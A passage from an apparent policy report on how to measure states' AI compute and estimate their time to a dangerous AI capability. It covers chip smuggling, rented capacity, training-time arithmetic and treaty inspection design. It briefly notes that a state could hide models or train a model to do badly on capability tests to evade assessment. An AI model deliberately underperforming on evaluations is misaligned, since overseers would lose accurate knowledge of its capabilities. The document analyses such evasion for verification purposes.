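How an index assigns compute to states barely affects the top two places but greatly affects the rest. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the Oxford paper behind the cloud census, separates the location of data centres, the nationality of their owners and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. By location, 33 countries have AI computing capacity. If the owner must also be domestic, all but the United States, China and a handful of European countries drop to zero. A zero understates the capacity of countries with small local providers, because the census leaves those providers out.

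*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment value. The paper found no operator for another 36 percent of the value, so the American share could be between 48 and 84 percent. It criticises earlier studies, including the supercomputer register, for comparing countries by location alone, because a government can also claim legal authority over its own companies' operations abroad.

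*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, November 2026) records location and ownership separately for 47 countries. Liu and Turobov find that Swiss companies supply nine of the 137 elements in the AI supply chain, while only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one element linked to its companies and four on its territory. They stress that neither location nor ownership by itself gives a government control.

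The right coding depends on what a government is trying to do. A government openly defying the United States might seize American-owned chips on its own soil, though it could lose their owners' engineers and spare parts. It would quickly lose access to chips it rents abroad. In a secret project, those rented chips might be the most useful, since they attract little attention. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say.

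Ownership alone can be a badly misleading measure of who is able to build advanced models. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers, are credited with almost none of the computing power they use. This doesn't affect the US total, because their cloud partners are mostly American too, but it does affect China's.

ChinaTalk's estimates show by how much. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

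| Chips credited to China | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |
| The same, with Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling | 3.99 million | 20% |

The top row is higher than Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent mainly because it includes chips from smaller Chinese designers. A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing power that Chinese companies need and also reached about 2.8 million, though its author warned that both estimates could be wrong.

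Rented capacity is the most uncertain part. King puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the lower figure is more likely. A Carnegie Endowment study from May 2026 finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. The Carnegie evidence is more convincing, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, not with users in China. TechSpot reports that US rules bar the sale of the best chips to China but let foreign data centres buy them and rent them to Chinese customers.

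Smuggled chips are the AI counterpart of a secret enrichment plant. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and news reports that cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, then combines the result with an estimate based on sellers in China. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80 percent.

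Trade records offer a partial check on chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A mismatch like this can reveal a smuggling route but not who has the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that US officials are considering ways to verify a chip's location remotely. Until they can do that, an index should give the number of smuggled chips as a range and revise past years when new cases emerge, as the nuclear dataset does with secret plants.

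How an index counts chips doesn't change whether China could train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Even ChinaTalk's smallest category, the 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, is more than 11 times what a 100-day run needs, although those chips are probably scattered among many owners. The counting method matters much more for a state with 50,000 chips on its territory, all run by an American company, because that state could have enough chips for such a run if they are counted by location but none if they are counted by ownership.

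### Would a statistical model help?

A latent-variable model, like the one Smith and Spaniel built for nuclear proficiency, could replace the expert panel's weights with estimated ones and give each state a margin of error. It would need indicators that some states have and others lack. Having a national AI strategy would separate very few of them. More promising candidates include:

- a single site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents
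- a domestic company that runs AI data centres
- several hundred experienced AI engineers working in the country
- enough spare electricity for another large site (Colossus needs about 300 megawatts).

Some of these indicators overlap, as the nuclear ones do, because a single huge data centre may meet the first two. Yes-or-no indicators would also hide differences in scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in northern China, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Both would easily meet the first indicator.

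The builder would also need known cases to check the scores against, and these are scarce. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Training at that scale costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars, so passing the threshold is weak evidence of dangerous capabilities. A much higher threshold would leave almost no successes outside the United States and China, compared with ten countries that have built nuclear weapons. Hymans's data include seven unsuccessful nuclear weapons programmes, but there is no similar list of failed national AI projects. Without one, nobody can tell which of the resources measured by the index a project needs.

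One possible test is to fit the model to data from 2022 and see whether it predicts which states had trained an AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Past training runs couldn't also be used as indicators, because that would make the test partly circular. Even if the model passed, it might not stay accurate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it would grow nearly 40-fold in four years, so a site that set a state apart in 2022 could be unremarkable by 2026.

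For now, separate figures would be more useful than one score: the computing power on a state's territory, the share its own companies control, the amount it rents abroad, the size of its largest single site, and the number of researchers working in the country. An analyst could then exclude rented chips when considering an open break with the United States and include them when considering an undetected project.

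## How could the time from a civilian AI base to a dangerous capability be estimated?

Analysts could calculate how long a state's chips would need to train a suitable model, measure how far followers trail the leading developers, or ask experts for a forecast. None of these methods gives a reliable estimate yet. The calculation can produce anything from two days to five months for the same chips, because nobody knows how much training compute a given capability requires.

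No government, institute or treaty proposal appears to have published such an estimate for any country, so none of the three methods is established practice. The September 2026 proposal aims to keep everyone two to three years from dangerous AI, but it doesn't estimate how far away any country is now. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits compute instead of time. One of its limits would ban anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to refine an existing model, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. The largest group of chips the treaty would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need six to eight months to perform that many operations, depending on how fully the developer uses them, but the limit doesn't correspond to any particular capability.

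The closest thing to a breakout time is the catch-up time in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development. The catch-up time is how long a country that secretly broke the pause would need to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. Gan starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival six months behind would need about 12 months. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries. The catch-up time also measures progress to the leader's level, which may be above or below the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

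### Calculating the training run

The calculation resembles the one for enrichment, with training compute in place of separative work:

training time = compute needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a state has 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice, a share known as utilisation, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The training run then takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

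Inspectors could check the chips and how the state uses them, and plausible errors there make a modest difference. At 30 percent utilisation the run takes 193 days, and with half as many chips it takes 289. The compute needed is much less certain. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the run to about two weeks, and Epoch AI's data on three models with similar scores on its general index of capability suggest that even larger differences are possible:

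| Model | Released | Score | Estimated training compute | Time on the state's 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 145 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Under 2 days |

Epoch AI labels the first two compute estimates speculative. Only part of the 86-fold difference in compute between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 comes from six months of progress. GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and took less than a seventh of the compute, so differences between developers account for much of the gap. Kimi's developer may also have trained it partly on stronger models' answers, which saves compute without better algorithms.

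The estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, between threefold and sixtyfold a year, are a better basis for forecasting. A year from now, the 145-day run would take 48 days at the threefold rate and less than three days at the sixtyfold rate.

A state with few chips might therefore finish sooner by starting later. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take four years if it began today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the state would finish soonest by waiting 16 months and then training for 11, a total of 27 months. At the sixtyfold rate, it should wait eight months and train for three. These estimates assume that the state can use the improved methods, which other developers might keep secret. Delaying uranium enrichment, by contrast, never makes a centrifuge plant finish sooner.

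The training run is only part of the job. The state also has to gather the chips in one place, prepare the data and refine the trained model. It can prepare the data while it gathers the chips, so:

time to dangerous capability = the longer of chip-gathering and data preparation + training time + refinement

Building a data centre can take longer than training a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a site drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months. The table below uses those figures, with illustrative assumptions of three months to prepare data and two to refine the model.

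| | Chips already in one place | Must build a data centre | Already holds suitable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data | 3 months | 4–12 months | None |
| Training | 5 months | 5 months | None |
| Refinement | 2 months | 2 months | Up to 2 months |
| **Total** | **10 months** | **11–19 months** | **Up to 2 months** |

If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the training run to two weeks, the first total falls only to five and a half months. Most of what remains is data preparation and refinement, for which there is no formula.

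For some capabilities, the last column already applies to everyone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. If that counts as the dangerous capability, any state with suitable chips can have it as soon as the weights are downloaded.

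### Measuring how far followers trail

The second method uses how far followers have lagged behind leaders in the past. For each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate needs to include its date.

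The answer also depends on the test. Epoch AI uses its general index, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with private ones. Finke compares the United States with China, rather than closed models with open ones.

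| What the lag covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| The same, for the best American open model | 6 months | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Nine public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
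| Eight private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| China behind the United States | About 7 months | Finke |

The longer lag on private tests may mean developers train their models to do well on public ones. The cybersecurity figure is more useful than the general ones to anyone worried about cyberattacks, because it concerns that specific danger.

All these lags are for followers that had a leader to learn from. A follower can read the leader's published research, hire people who know its methods and train its own model on answers from the leader's model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to imitate and worse methods to steal.

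Gan's model gives a sense of how much this could matter. A follower closes a gap G in capability at the speed a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If both countries keep moving at the same pace, the lag is:

lag = G / (a + δG)

If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, and has to rely increasingly on its own research. The time it needs is then:

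catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A six-month lag corresponds to a 12-month catch-up time only if learning from the leader accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the follower could learn nothing from the leader, it would need G/a, or about 29 months, to catch up. The same follower can therefore be six, 12 or 29 months away, depending on what the leader does and reveals. The 29-month figure is very sensitive to the assumed lag. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, it becomes 67 months if the lag is four months and 19 if the lag is eight. These figures also assume that the follower's own research doesn't speed up.

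A shrinking lag between open and closed models is also a poor basis for a forecast. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But as they got closer, they would have less to learn from closed models, so their progress might slow.

Unreleased models distort the figures further. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company withholds a model for four months before releasing it, a measured lag of three months is really seven. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, the measured lag could fall to zero as open models matched the last public one, even if the real gap was growing. Followers can also hide models, and a state with a secret weapons-related project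 would have good reason to do so.

Once a closed model has a dangerous capability, the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests how soon anyone with enough chips will be able to download and run a model that has it too. The lag can't show how long the first developer will take to reach that capability, or how long a state would need if companies stopped publishing weights.

### Asking experts

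Experts could consider evidence that the other methods leave out, such as the skill of a state's engineers or the quality of its unpublished research. But forecasts of advanced AI are usually about when the leading company will reach a milestone. Estimating breakout time means forecasting how long a particular state would take after deciding to try.

Even estimates of narrower quantities vary widely. The AI Futures Project put the follower's lag at four to eight months, and Gan shows that varying only the lag across this range reduces the share of progress due to learning from the leader from 94 percent to 58 percent. The project's worked example allows 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan recalculates the main results with 36 months because a slower path is also plausible.

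Other predictions are too vague to score. For example, Amodei writes that AI may be capable of full recursive self-improvement "in the near future". Miller could not score the vaguest intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation for the same reason.

The spread of a forecast can matter more than its median. Suppose two panels of experts both give a median of 12 months for a state to reach a dangerous capability. The first panel is 80 percent sure that it will take between eight and 18 months, and the second is 80 percent sure that it will take between three and 48 months. If other governments need four months to respond, and each forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that they will be too late is well under 1 percent by the first forecast and about 15 percent by the second.

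The narrower forecast isn't necessarily better, either. AI experts may be as overconfident as the officials Friedman studied, and they would have few completed cases to check their forecasts against. They would also rely on much the same public evidence, so their agreement would be weaker support than it appears.

### What an agreement could do with the number

A time estimate could give negotiators a common unit for comparing restrictions, as the one-year target did in 2015. AI forecasters already compare proposals by time, but they estimate how long a rule would delay the leading developers, not how long any state would need to reach a capability.

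One such rule is the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of its effect, and of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
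|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. In August, he and his colleagues suggested about nine months.

In the same modelling, another of Anthropic's measures looks much less effective. The company has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, but the project estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues in the meantime. Someone who saw only the announcements might think six weeks was a bigger step than 14 days, so converting both into the same unit is useful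 even if the exact numbers are wrong.

A time estimate could also determine how much notice a country must give before leaving an agreement. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The members would need time to withdraw and stay ahead, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months, the fastest that a data centre has been built so far. That is shorter than most of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. The newcomer would still have to train its model after finishing the data centre, which would give the members some extra time. But if it rented a data centre or already had one, the members could not rely on the construction time to protect them.

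The third use is to decide how much inspection an agreement needs. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides keep to a pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes its own development. If p is the chance of being found out in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 percent. If the other side has 12 months to discover the cheating, its inspectors need to be able to uncover a continuing violation within about 31 months on average.

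However, the time available shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips and needs less time:

| When the follower starts to cheat | Time to reach the leader's level | Average time in which inspectors must uncover cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 31 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 22 months |
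| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Better inspection costs more, and in the example neither country will pay for an average faster than 18 months. The agreement therefore stops working after about 19 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, because the catch-up time would fall more slowly.

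The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not predictions. The example also sets a low standard for inspection. A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To catch 90 percent of attempts within 12 months, inspectors would have to uncover violations in about five months on average. That would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

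### False precision, gaming and pre-emption

The most obvious objection is that the total of "ten months" is falsely precise, because the training run it includes could take five months or two days. For Iran's permitted centrifuges, the range of published ratings changed breakout time by a factor of less than three, while the estimated compute for the three AI models with similar scores differs by a factor of 86.

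Publishing a range of estimates and the inputs behind it would help. Some comparisons between estimates are also more reliable than the estimates themselves. Doubling the number of chips halves the length of the training run, however much compute the capability needs. An analyst can therefore say with some confidence that one limit on chips would make the run twice as long as another, without knowing whether the run takes a week or a year. This is enough to compare two drafts of a treaty, but not to decide how quickly inspectors must report a violation.

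Governments and companies could also manipulate the estimate. A state that wanted to look harmless could keep its best model secret, train a model to do badly on the tests, or report that its chips were busy serving customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring capability partly with private tests and giving outside auditors access to company systems to check how developers use their chips.

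The rule they propose as an example could also make the estimate misleading. It would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent, and with 5 percent of its 100,000 chips, the hypothetical state would need almost eight years for its 145-day training run. But a state that broke the rule could return all its chips to training and finish the run in 145 days. The estimate should therefore count every chip that a state could redirect, just as estimates for Iran had to count the centrifuges in storage.

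A more dangerous effect would be pressure to attack first. If a published estimate showed that a rival was two months from a dangerous capability, a government might bomb the rival's data centres before then, even though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Collecting the inputs is also risky, because an attacker could use a list of where a state keeps its chips to choose targets. Gan cites earlier research which found that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, and the model leaves out that risk.

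The best reply is that without an agreed number, governments will make their own guesses, which may be worse. Iran's adversaries have had to guess in this way when they had no inspectors. An agreement can also reduce what a country gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a country that broke it would find it harder to build a large lead.

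A government that discovers cheating can also restart its own AI development instead of attacking, as countries do in Gan's model. This works only if it has enough time. In the model, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The less time the government has, the less it can achieve by restarting and the more tempting an attack becomes. Publishing an estimate of that time is therefore most dangerous when the estimate is short, and an agreement that lengthened the actual time would reduce the pressure to attack.
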